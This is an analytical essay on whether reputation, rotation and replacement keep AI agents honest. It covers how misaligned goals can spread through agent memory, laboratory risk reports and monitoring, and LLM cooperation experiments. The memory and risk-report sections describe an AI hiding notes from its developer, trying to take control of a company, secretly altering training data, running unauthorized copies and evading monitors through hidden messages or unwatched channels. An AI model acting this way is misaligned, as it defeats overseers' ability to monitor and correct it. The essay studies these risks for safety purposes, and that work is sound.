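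These assumptions hold for a human reviewer and an operator that employs people. They hold less clearly if the agent itself deals with the reviewer, because the agent would have to recognise the reviewer across sessions, have something to offer, and care about the result. If the reviewer is another AI, favours may not influence it at all. But two copies of one model could overlook the same mistakes because they share weaknesses, and shortening their relationship would not help.

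An operator can also exploit a long-serving reviewer without colluding with it. In the kickback example, the operator stayed honest at d = 0.9 if the firm caught at least 56% of kickbacks. Suppose the reviewer checks 60% of orders but never opens one worth less than 500. Once the operator notices, it can take kickbacks on small orders without risk. An agent with persistent memory could find this pattern from a list of which orders drew questions. Experiments are needed to show whether current models would use it. Choosing orders at random removes the pattern, provided every order has a high enough chance of being picked.

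### When the wish to look good makes decisions worse

In Holmstrom's model of career concerns, managers work harder to appear capable, which benefits their employers. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic to show that concern for reputation can also destroy all the value of a relationship. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets* (2024) explains the argument step by step.

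Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the customer a payoff of 1, and the wrong one a payoff of -2. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the customer, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Each customer comes once, and can see which repairs the mechanic did earlier but not whether the cars needed them. After enough engine replacements in a row, customers decide the mechanic is probably bad and stop coming.

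Now take a good mechanic who is one engine short of that point, with a customer who really does need an engine. Fitting it brings the mechanic 1 and then no more work. An unnecessary tune-up costs 2, but it proves that the mechanic is good, because a bad one never does tune-ups. At d = 0.9 it is worth

−2 + 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 7

so the good mechanic does the tune-up. The customer can foresee this. A mechanic who always does tune-ups is right half the time, which gives the customer an average loss of 0.5, so the customer stays away. Customers therefore stop coming one engine earlier than before, and the same reasoning applies at that point too, all the way back to the first customer. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even if nearly all mechanics are good.

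This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, some trade can survive, but its value to customers and good mechanics shrinks towards zero as mechanics become more patient. The result also fails if enough mechanics (a little over a third, with these payoffs) do the right repair regardless of their reputation. Ely and Välimäki add that the losses are avoidable when all parties, not just the mechanic, have long-run aims.

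An honest purchasing operator could face the same pressure. If customers see its agent keep choosing an expensive supplier, they may suspect kickbacks, so the operator may switch to a cheap, unreliable one to protect its reputation. Real customers do react to the verdicts they see. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that consumers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where they had passed than to one where they had failed. This puts pressure on inspectors to be lenient. Their leniency is a different distortion from the mechanic's, but it also comes from wanting repeat business.

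Shortening the public record does not necessarily solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) changes the mechanic example so that customers see only recent repairs. A long record still does harm, because when one customer stays away, later customers do too. Shortening the record enough removes the harm, but customers then learn too little from it to change their decisions. An outcome between these two is possible if customers see a random sample of past repairs in which older ones appear less often.

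A long-lived principal can also run into trouble. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) models a principal who decides each period whether to keep trying an agent of unknown ability. The agent cares only about how long the trial lasts. An able agent sometimes has a good project, sometimes a risky one and sometimes nothing useful, while an incapable agent never has anything useful. A success proves that the agent is able, and failures do not directly harm the agent.

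Suppose a risky deal with a new supplier has a 20% chance of saving the firm 30 and would otherwise cost it 20, for an average loss of 10. An able agent that has not yet proved itself still wants to take the deal, because a success would secure its place. The firm would like to reward it for turning the deal down. But an incapable agent can turn the deal down just as easily, so the firm would keep useless agents too.

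Deb and colleagues find that if the firm needs this restraint to make a trial worthwhile, it never tries the agent. This can happen even when the firm is almost certain that the agent is able. The result assumes that the firm will not drop an agent completely as soon as it proves its ability. If both sides can agree to part at that point, trials become possible again, because the agent no longer gains by gambling for a success. Deb and colleagues use this to defend term limits for politicians, including good ones.

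An operator paid per task wants to be kept and may lose little when a gamble fails, so the model of Deb and colleagues fits quite well. A deposit or legal liability would reduce the operator's incentive to gamble. An AI model whose goals end with its session would not gamble to be kept, although training that rewards visible success might still lead it to gamble. The assumption that only the expert can judge what was needed is weaker for AI than for mechanics. A firm can give a second AI model the information that the agent had and compare their choices, as long as the agent did not select that information.

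### Rotation and more honest reports

Organisations have long moved staff between posts to limit such problems. The best evidence that this can work comes from a bank in Argentina. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008, later published in the *Journal of Finance*) studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and also rated its risk every month. Officers who reported that a borrower was in trouble therefore cast doubt on their own lending recommendations.

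Bank policy recommended that no officer stay with a borrower for more than three years. Relationships that reached month 34 had a 58% chance of ending within three months, compared with less than 5% in any one month during the first two and a half years. The rotation date depended on when the relationship began, so officers could anticipate it, and it was not a reaction to the borrower's financial health. To separate changes in reporting from changes in the borrowers, Hertzberg and colleagues compared each rating with the ratings other banks gave the same firm at the same time.

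Ratings became less informative and more optimistic during the first two years. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest grade, after controlling for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points. Rotation was close, and officers had started to downgrade the weak firms. The bank used the better information, and its lending to these borrowers rose by about 41% relative to their borrowing elsewhere.

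Two checks support this finding. Officers who were due to move but ended up staying showed the same change in the third year, so the change came from the prospect of being replaced, not from the replacement itself. Risk scores that a computer calculated from financial data, with no discretion for the officer, showed no such change.

The officers' careers suggest why the prospect of rotation mattered. Downgrading a borrower in the third year led to a 15% fall in the number of firms an officer managed. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage was several times larger (the working paper gives both two to four times and four to five times). Successors could report problems in their first six months without harming themselves, because nobody blamed them for the old loans. So an officer who expected a successor was better off reporting the bad news first. Officers in the oldest quarter,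 whose reputations were already established, did not change their ratings as rotation approached.

All but one of the officers who handed over a borrower still worked at the bank at the end of the seven-year sample, so a successor's discovery could still hurt them. A firm that changes its purchasing agent every few months gets this benefit only if the old operator still has a reputation or future business with the firm to lose. The firm also needs a successor with a reason to report what it finds. A new agent from the same operator has no such reason, and one built on the same model may miss the same errors.

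The firm can benefit from a successor's fresh look at the orders even if the prospect of a successor does not influence the model. It can also get that look without replacing anyone, by giving a second agent a copy of last month's work. For people, Hertzberg and colleagues suggest random rotation, because the threat of rotation worked even on officers who stayed and each handover is costly. Their evidence comes from relationships that lasted nearly three years, and they do not estimate how often a bank should rotate its staff.

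### What rotation costs

Hertzberg and colleagues suspect that the bank waited three years because an officer learns things about a borrower that are hard to pass on. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, find that high staff turnover makes banks worse at producing information and increases their risk, especially when it takes away experience and expertise. Turnover is broader than planned rotation because it includes people who leave the bank, but both can remove someone who knows the job.

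Rotation can also weaken incentives. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied one-year crop loans from an Indian public-sector bank that moved its officers after about three years. The farmers had no financial reports, so officers relied on judgements that nobody else could check. Loans made near the end of an officer's expected term would fall due under a successor. Loans made in the last six months of that term were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

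Bhowal and colleagues attribute this mainly to shirking. When a loan went bad, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower carelessly or the second had failed to follow up, so neither had much reason to make an effort. Lost familiarity does not explain the result well, because rotation did just as much damage when the officer had no earlier relationship with the borrower. Fear of exposure did make officers more careful about things a successor could check. Near the end of their terms, they were less likely to lend to farmers with a previous default on the bank's books.

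A purchasing agent's work includes both sorts of information. A successor can check whether an invoice was above the market price that day, but can't easily tell whether a supplier seemed trustworthy in January. Keeping the quotes and messages the agent saw would let the successor check more of its decisions. The agent also shouldn't know exactly when its term will end, because it could then take less care with orders whose results will arrive after that.

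Replacing an AI agent should lose less knowledge than replacing a loan officer, because the firm can copy the agent's notes. But the notes also contain the old agent's justification for each purchase, and a successor that starts from these justifications is a less independent check. The firm can reduce this problem by having the successor review recent orders against invoices and market prices before it sees the notes.

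## Theory: whether goals can pass from session to session through memory

Goal carry-over happens when an aim adopted in one session shapes later sessions through saved information. An agent's next session, or a successor that reads its notes, may take on its aims as well as its knowledge. If this happens often, the memory that makes an agent useful to a firm can also gradually change the agent's goals.

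### How a saved belief can act like a new goal

The simplest version of the argument doesn't require the agent's goals to change at all. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, points out that the way anyone pursues a goal depends on what they believe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Alignment is the match between an AI's aims and the ones its developers intended.)

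Suppose a model has been trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. In one session, the agent reasons about who counts as a person, concludes that some animals or AI systems do, and saves that conclusion to memory. In later sessions, it treats the conclusion as an established fact. Its weights and the wording of its aim haven't changed, but it now applies the aim to those animals or AI systems too, and may weigh their interests against its user's. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals.

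Most of what an agent learns, such as which folder a report belongs in, only makes it better at its job. But Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate this learning from learning that changes an agent's aims. A purchasing agent told to use reliable suppliers will buy differently, as intended, once a note changes which suppliers it considers reliable. A filter that blocked every note that changed the agent's behaviour would also block the useful ones.

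An agent might also reflect on its beliefs and values and try to make them consistent. Herd calls this "value crystallization" and does not predict whether it would make an agent safer or more dangerous. The result could depend on what the agent happened to consider first. Aligning the underlying model would still matter, because the model does the reasoning, but it might not be enough.

Herd, writing in April 2025, knew of no agents that directed their own long-term learning; developers chose what their agents should retain. Agents such as OpenClaw can now write to their own memory files.

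### How a rare aim could become common

*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a Redwood Research essay by Alex Mallen (2025), gives a reason to expect that the changes saved beliefs make to an agent's aims won't largely cancel out, as they might if their directions were random. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread by being copied.

If different sessions of an agent end up with slightly different aims, the long-range aims are the most likely to appear in notes to later sessions. An agent whose aim would take months to achieve has a reason to influence later sessions, because they will work towards the aim if they share it. It has no such reason if its aim ends with the current task, such as finishing an order quickly. Mallen adds that long-range aims are dangerous because many of them involve gaining influence.

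In Mallen's example, an AI dislikes some aspect of how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it does nothing of lasting importance about this. Occasionally it leaves a prominent note in its memory to make later sessions care more about AI welfare, and hides this from the developer because it expects the developer to object to the cost. As these notes accumulate, later sessions could come to care enough about AI welfare to try to take control of the company.

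A long-range aim changes the incentives described earlier. An agent with such an aim might refuse a kickback to avoid being replaced, a risk that would not deter an agent that values nothing beyond its session. But it would have the same reason to hide the aim and make itself hard to replace. The threat of replacement would give the firm influence over the agent only because the agent was pursuing something the firm did not choose.

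Aims can also spread from session to session without any plan. Suppose Supplier A is the only one to deliver during a shortage in March, and the purchasing agent saves a note: "Supplier A kept us supplied. Protect this relationship." In April, another session compares a quote of 100 from Supplier A with one of 90 from a rival. It finds the note in memory, buys from Supplier A, and saves a second note: "Chose A again to protect the relationship." The next search returns two notes in Supplier A's favour and no record of the extra 10 the agent paid.

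In a system like OpenClaw's, which promotes notes that searches often return, the preference could soon reach every session. By summer the agent would have a policy of favouring Supplier A, although the firm never set one and the agent's decision in each session was fairly reasonable given what it had read.

Whether an aim spreads depends on how many new notes each old one leads to. Suppose 20 sessions read a note before it drops out of use, and one reading in ten leads the agent to write another note with the same aim. Each note then produces two more. If each round takes a week, one note in the first week leads to 16 new ones in the fifth and 512 in the tenth, although growth would slow once most sessions were already reading such notes. If only one reading in a hundred leads to a new note, each note produces 0.2 more, and the aim dies out after an average of

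1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

notes, including the original. An aim has to produce at least one new note per old note to last. These numbers are only illustrative, and experiments on drift in ordinary use give a better idea of what happens in practice. But they show why Mallen concentrates on long-range aims, which give the agent a reason to write the next note.

Mallen expects developers to prevent much of the accidental spread, because they would notice an agent misusing its memory. Mallen worries more about deliberate spread, because the AI would be trying to get around the countermeasures.

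### Why tests before release could miss it

Developers test a model before release by placing it in many situations and looking for bad behaviour. Suppose the agent writes a troublesome note in one session out of 10,000. A test of 500 sessions would have about a 5% chance of including such a session:

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A company that ran 1,000 sessions a day would get one about every ten days.

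Longer tests would help, but Mallen argues that a dangerous aim might become common only after an agent had run for far longer than its developer could feasibly test it. Testers could fill a memory with as many invented notes as a real agent would have, but they couldn't easily reproduce the history of a real memory, in which each note affected what later sessions wrote and which notes survived.

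Mallen returned to the subject in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), which compares this risk with deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a model leaves training with bad aims that it conceals. A model that acquires a bad aim after release doesn't have to hide it throughout most of training and testing, as a deceptive model does. Mallen therefore concludes that spread during deployment might become possible in less capable models than deception would. An AI might also consider ambitious strategies only when it clearly has real computers and people to work with, which is hard to simulate in a test.

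In 2025 Mallen called the risk speculative because there were no clear examples. The 2026 essay mentions one partial example, the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

### Whether ordinary use would weed out bad aims

One might reply that deployment shapes an agent's notes much less strongly than training shapes a model's weights. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of attempts towards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well. Firms also keep notes because they are helpful, so a firm that caught its agent overpaying Supplier A would delete the note responsible. Good habits could spread in the same way as bad ones. For example, an agent that once saved a note to check with the firm before paying in advance might keep checking.

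This is probably right about aims that do visible damage. But a firm can delete a note only if it connects the note to a loss, and in the example the firm sees an invoice for 100 and never learns about the quote for 90. A note survives if searches return it and the agent acts on it, whether or not the firm benefits. Vague advice is more likely to survive, because "protect long-standing relationships" is relevant to many more searches than a note about one faulty delivery. If the selection is weak, it will also be slow to remove bad notes.

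Ordinary use should reduce the number of bad goals, but those that remain will tend to be hard to notice. An agent that wants to preserve a long-term goal has a reason to avoid causing damage that would lead someone to look for it.

### Whether people could read the notes

Mallen recommends storing memories as text that people can read. This would be a strong defence against a note that openly urged later sessions to deceive the firm. The AI in Mallen's welfare example lacks this defence because people cannot read its memory.

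Reading helps less when the note looks sensible. If a monitor checks 10% of sessions at random and 30 sessions read the note about Supplier A, there is a 96% chance that the monitor will see it at least once:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

But the monitor also has to recognise the note as a problem. If it mistakes the note for ordinary business advice the first time, it will probably do so every time, so checking more sessions won't help much. Mallen also warns that AIs may find it easy to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and that developers may give up readable memory if other formats work better.

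A note's effect on the agent's choices may be more revealing than its wording. Mallen suggests looking for memories that change an AI's behaviour in worrying ways, and for ones that sessions refer to unusually often. The firm could give its agent the quotes of 100 and 90 with and without the note, and see whether the choice changed. The firm would still have to decide whether Supplier A's reliability was worth the extra 10, but it would know about the trade-off.

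Mallen also suggests having a copy of the model check the agent's work without access to its memory. The notes cannot have influenced this copy, but it may lack the information it needs to see that something is wrong.

### Whether a reset would end it

Deleting an agent's notes returns it to its state at release, provided its weights have not changed. If a developer has trained the model on past sessions, the developer can restore a version saved before that training. Mallen regards this as an advantage because developers can almost always return to the original model, which was mostly well behaved, and can even ask it to help look for the problem.

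A firm that clears the memory on a fixed schedule doesn't have to detect anything first. In the example where each note led to two more, clearing the memory every four weeks would stop the growth at eight new notes a week. But whatever prompted the first note could prompt another after the reset. The firm would also lose the useful notes, and in the earlier example an agent that started without them made mistakes costing 50.

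Clearing the memory also doesn't remove what the agent has already written elsewhere, such as comments in a shared codebase or messages to staff, which later sessions may read. Mallen's welfare example ends with the AI secretly altering the training data for future models, which deleting its notes would not undo. Resets therefore work best before a goal has spread beyond the memory.

### How Anthropic's case for safety depends on this

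Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that its own use of them is safe, partly because aims and plans cannot spread unnoticed. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low but not negligible". The report accepts that the model might become misaligned in unusual situations that testing missed, but argues in a section on "propagation" that a session where this happened would have trouble passing the misalignment on to many others.

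Anthropic expects deployment constraints to stop the model from widely sharing the unusual text that triggered its misalignment, or complex plans for causing a catastrophe, without anyone noticing. A session could edit code, send internal messages or ask users to post on social media, but these channels carry plain text, and automated monitors or employees watch them. If a large amount of this information reached hundreds of instances (running copies of the model) in a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. Most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so the company would probably have time to stop the spread. The first attempt to spread the information might also fail, or make the model behave so erratically that someone noticed.

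This argument is good for large or complicated messages that spread fast, but weaker for a short note that reads like ordinary advice and spreads over several months. Anthropic could reply that such a note is too vague for agents to use in organising a catastrophe. Mallen largely agrees for current models, and expects that people would probably notice any serious misbehaviour that resulted, even if the note spread subtly. But the argument does little to reassure a firm that uses a purchasing agent, which can lose a lot of money without any catastrophe.

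Anthropic's monitoring was also incomplete. Its main automated monitor checked at least 10% of prompts from most internal users of Claude Code, its programming agent, and the company had not tested its monitors end to end. It had no sabotage monitoring for outside customers beyond ordinary channels for reporting problems.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It repeats much of the February section but qualifies it in several places. It omits the earlier claim that a session that became misaligned was very unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe within a single context window. It also gives less weight to the chance that someone will notice the spread, saying that this limits risk only for attacks that take days and for damage that people can repair.

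The update also considers how models might evade the monitors, either by communicating in text that people cannot interpret or by finding a channel that nobody watches. Anthropic considers this risk low because Mythos Preview did not seem to encode its reasoning during training, and recent models often struggle to produce complex ciphers. Misalignment might also spread between agents on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. Anthropic thinks this risk is low too, partly because few people outside the company could use the model. That reason would no longer apply once a developer released a comparable model to the public.

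### Why Mallen expects the argument to fail

Mallen considers the April analysis largely good and agrees that the current risk is low, but disagrees about how long that will last. A key part of Anthropic's case is that getting around its monitoring and security would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually displays. Mallen expects this protection to disappear soon because developers are working to make models more reliable and better at planning. A more capable AI might run unauthorized copies of itself inside the company and use them to edit other instances' memory files and instructions, which would let it avoid the channels that people watch.

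Anthropic could argue that if earlier models did not spread misalignment, a slightly better one probably won't either. Mallen finds this somewhat reasonable when successive models and their uses are similar, but better planning and hacking are the abilities that would make such spread possible. In April, Anthropic gave less weight to past experience because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs.

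It could also argue that an AI does not choose when to become misaligned, so some attempts would come at bad moments and fail visibly. Mallen replies that a misaligned AI with no good opportunity may not try. An AI whose aim ends with its session can only act during that session, which makes it easier to catch, while one with a long-range aim can leave the attempt to a later session.

Mallen also found that the overall risk assessment in the April update did not return to propagation, and asked Anthropic to consider whether a model's motivations stay stable throughout deployment. Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had not discussed the risk of propagation in their documents for the specific models Mallen examined, although Meta did assess the wider risk of losing control of its model.

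### What changed in August

Anthropic published its next full report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The new rating is therefore not a direct response to Mallen's argument.

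Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rebuilds the case around eight claims. Propagation, which had its own section in both earlier documents, is not in any of their headings. Anthropic may not have dropped the argument, since the case still depends on people detecting misaligned behaviour and stopping it in time. The new claims also treat reversible and irreversible threats separately, in line with the narrower wording adopted in April.

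The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Mowshowitz points out that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Mallen expects models to develop these capabilities.

The August report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a broad range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears in situations narrow enough for testing to miss. If goals carry over through memory, context-dependent misalignment could become pervasive after release. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment as a property of a computation that a model performs "in a given context". A retrieved note is part of that context, so by this definition the same weights could be aligned without the note and misaligned with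 it. Tests of the model without memories would then be poor evidence about an agent with a year of them. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Monitoring had expanded since February. In Mowshowitz's summary, one monitor checks what the model writes when it reasons at length, and covers all such output from the most common agent programs for most internal users. A second monitor also checks what the model reads, for a quarter of the potentially important actions in the most common coding programs. Either monitor could catch the session in which the model writes a note, but only the second could detect that note influencing a later session, because a saved note enters a session as something the model reads.

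Researchers then review about 50 flagged cases a week. A filter first reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also removed most of the genuine cases. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time, because it discovered only in a large retrospective review that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs. According to *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the report describes agents that refused a task after one recorded its discomfort in a shared notebook.

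Outside scrutiny of the new case has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed it for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not independently check how well the monitors work.

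## Experiments: whether language models behave better when they have a future to lose

A lasting identity improves an agent's conduct only if someone gives up a gain today to protect income later. An operator with customers to lose has a reason to do this. To test whether language models also give up immediate gains for later ones, researchers have them play games for points and vary how likely the players are to meet again or what they know about each other's past.

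Many of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game that pairs of members play in Friedman and Resnick's model. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns more points in a single round. But if one defection would end cooperation for good, then by the reasoning in the kickback example, cooperating earns at least as many points on average when the chance of another round is at least 50%.

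### Four reasons a model might cooperate

A model may cooperate because it calculates that defecting would lose it points later. It may also be imitating people, because its training text describes how people play such games. Its developer may have trained it to be nice to whoever it deals with. Or it may be following its prompt, which might include an instruction to maximise its score or play a particular sort of character.

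Good conduct depends on the future in the way the theory requires only if the model calculates its future payoffs. Such a model should defect when it knows a round is the last or when another round is unlikely, while a model that is simply disposed to cooperate should still do so. A model that imitates people should do roughly what they do under the same conditions. If the prompt's wording explains the cooperation, changing the wording should change the model's behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. A single cooperation rate can fit all of these explanations, so the most useful experiments compare the same model under different conditions.

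### Changing the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which language models played against each other and against ten classic strategies, such as copying the other player's last move. They told the models the payoffs and the chance that a match would end after each round, and instructed them to maximise their total score. The two more advanced models cooperated at these rates:

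| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini played in a calculating way, while GPT-4o mini played nicely and its score suffered. After each phase of a tournament, Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced low-scoring players with copies of high-scoring ones, and GPT-4o mini soon died out when the game had a 75% chance of ending.

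Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of players changed along the way, but this is unlikely to explain Gemini's collapse. When matches are that short, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, made before the model has seen anything its opponent does. So the change must have come mainly from the stated chance that the match would end. Gemini could still have been recalling textbook advice to defect in short games rather than working out the payoffs.

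*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) took an experiment originally run on people and repeated it with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It used slightly different payoffs, under which cooperation can be worthwhile once the chance of another round reaches about 54%.

| What the players knew | People who cooperated | Models that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| There would be exactly one round | 10% | 16% |
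| The chance of another round was 0% | 9% | 33% |
| The chance of another round was 50% | 27% | 38% |
| The chance of another round was 75% | 38% | 38% |

A game with a single round is the same as one with a 0% chance of another round, and people treated them alike. The models cooperated twice as often when the prompt gave a 0% chance of another round as when it described a single round. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 38% to 100%. The models were reacting to the wording, but this would look like foresight in an experiment that compared only a fixed single round with a 75% chance of another.

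The prompt also told the models that they were undergraduates at UCLA, which invited them to imitate people, yet they did not reproduce the steady rise in cooperation seen in people. Two models that reason at length before answering, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, cooperated less than 10% of the time in every condition. Not cooperating is the right choice in a single round, but with a 75% chance of another round, two players who both looked ahead could have done better by cooperating.

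A longer expected future does not always help. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested models in a game about trust, setting the chance of another round at six values between 70% and 95%. Most models did best at 92.5%. Above that, some improved and others got worse.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that cooperation between repeat partners in the prisoner's dilemma hardly changed as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. With the study's payoffs, cooperation can already be in a player's interest at 50%, so a calculating player would have no need to change its behaviour over that range. The result is therefore weaker evidence against calculation than it seems. To test for calculation, an experiment has to include chances above and below the threshold where cooperation becomes worthwhile, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did.

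### The last round

A known last round is a better test of whether a model cooperates out of calculation or niceness, because defecting in that round can't be punished later in the game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 play 20 rounds against scripted partners. The models cooperated in an average of 91% of rounds with generous partners, which rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection.

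In the last round with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude always cooperated. Gemini always cooperated if the researchers had described the partner as cooperative. If they had described it as competitive, Gemini cooperated more when the partner was pictured looking regretful after exploiting it than when the partner was pictured looking joyful. Neither the description nor the face changes what a player can gain by defecting in the last round, so Gemini's choices did not depend only on that gain.

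GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the incentive theory best, so a firm should worry most about it in the last week of a contract. Claude's behaviour at the end is more reassuring, but there is no sign that it cooperated because it expected later rounds. Claude also wasn't equally cooperative with every partner. When the scripted partners exploited cooperation, the three models cooperated in only 18% of rounds on average.

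De Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the payoffs, using a game in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. All three models cooperated every time. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time, and their explanations often mentioned matching what the partner did. Results from models of that generation, including many in the tables above, may therefore partly reflect copying the partner.

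Among smaller models, a final round makes less difference. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of seven open models the same records of past play. They told each model either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a game about using a shared resource, restraint rose from 44% in the final round to 59% when another round was likely. In a game about contributing to a common pool, about 73% contributed either way, even though not contributing in a final round always earns more.

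Correct calculation cannot explain most of those final-round contributions. The 15-point rise in the other game does not clearly show calculation either, because the prompt that promised more rounds also said that other players would see the action and that the goal was to earn points over the long run. Any of these three statements could have caused the rise.

### Meeting the same partner again

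Tewolde and colleagues provide the best evidence that repeated contact itself can change what models do. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. When the models played a game only once, nearly all defected, although GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time, average payoffs rose from 7% to 59% on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

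A general tendency to be nice would have shown up in the single games too, and the models were told to maximise points in both the single and repeated games. They may have recalled that cooperation is good advice in repeated games rather than worked it out. A firm may not care which, as long as the agent also behaves this way in situations that don't resemble a textbook game.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found a much smaller effect on language models. When the experimenters shuffled partners between rounds, people's cooperation fell from 56% to 29%. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, Gemma's cooperation fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. These models did not reproduce human behaviour or respond to the loss of a lasting partner as the theory predicts.

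### When strangers can see the record

A purchasing agent on a marketplace deals with many customers, so its account's history is supposed to give it the incentive to cooperate that a lasting partner would. Tewolde and colleagues tested this by giving each player a new partner every round and showing it that partner's recent actions. Payoffs reached only 32% of the way to the full-cooperation level. That share fell to 23% when players could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

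The details are not encouraging for reputation systems. Models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Contracts that automatically moved points between players worked much better, with cooperation reaching 80%.

Models can form impressions of each other. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents kept their memories through 50 games of Avalon, a game of hidden loyalties, and repeatedly described the same players in the same words, calling one "subtle" 38 times. Models also use reputation when someone has summarised it for them. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, models cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and in 42% with partners described as competitive. A short judgement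 of an agent's record may therefore influence other agents more than the record itself does.

A bad record deters no one unless customers act on it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for expert services, like the car repairs discussed earlier, with language models as both experts and customers. Repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts because the customers did not punish them. Among experts designed to value everyone's total gain, reputation reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment but increased unnecessary treatment.

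A longer record can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that many models defected when they saw no history, cooperated most when they saw about five rounds or fewer, and then cooperated less as the history grew. One explanation is that an old defection stays in view and slows the return of trust. Liu and colleagues compared models that could see two past rounds with ones that could see 40. The longer history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models before post-training (the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and satisfy preferences), and by 11 points after all the post-training they tested.

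There is less experimental evidence about changing names. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) asks seller agents with badly damaged reputations whether they would start again under a new identity with a clean record. Their interview answers are weaker evidence than choices in the market would be. It would be more informative to charge sellers for new names and find the price at which they keep their old ones.

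People may choose models by reputation even if the models ignore it. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models scored better. In repeated games with the same partner, the resulting population reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Without repeated play or a similar mechanism, switching lowered the already low payoffs further. This supports the earlier argument that selection can improve conduct without any model anticipating it, provided users can see how well each model does.

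### How much depends on the set-up

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from how they present the game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) recommends checking whether a result survives small changes to the instructions and to the format of the history. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave agents different personalities. Two GPT-4o agents with cooperative personalities always cooperated. Other pairs generally cooperated less in the last round of a repeated game than in a game they played once.

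A mistake about what the models know can reverse the interpretation of an experiment. An early version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reported that models cooperated 89% to 95% of the time in a game. Nobody had told the models the game's maximum length, so cooperation was a reasonable strategy. But the paper described the maximum as known, which made the cooperation seem to show that the models were not calculating, because a perfectly calculating player who knew the maximum would defect throughout.

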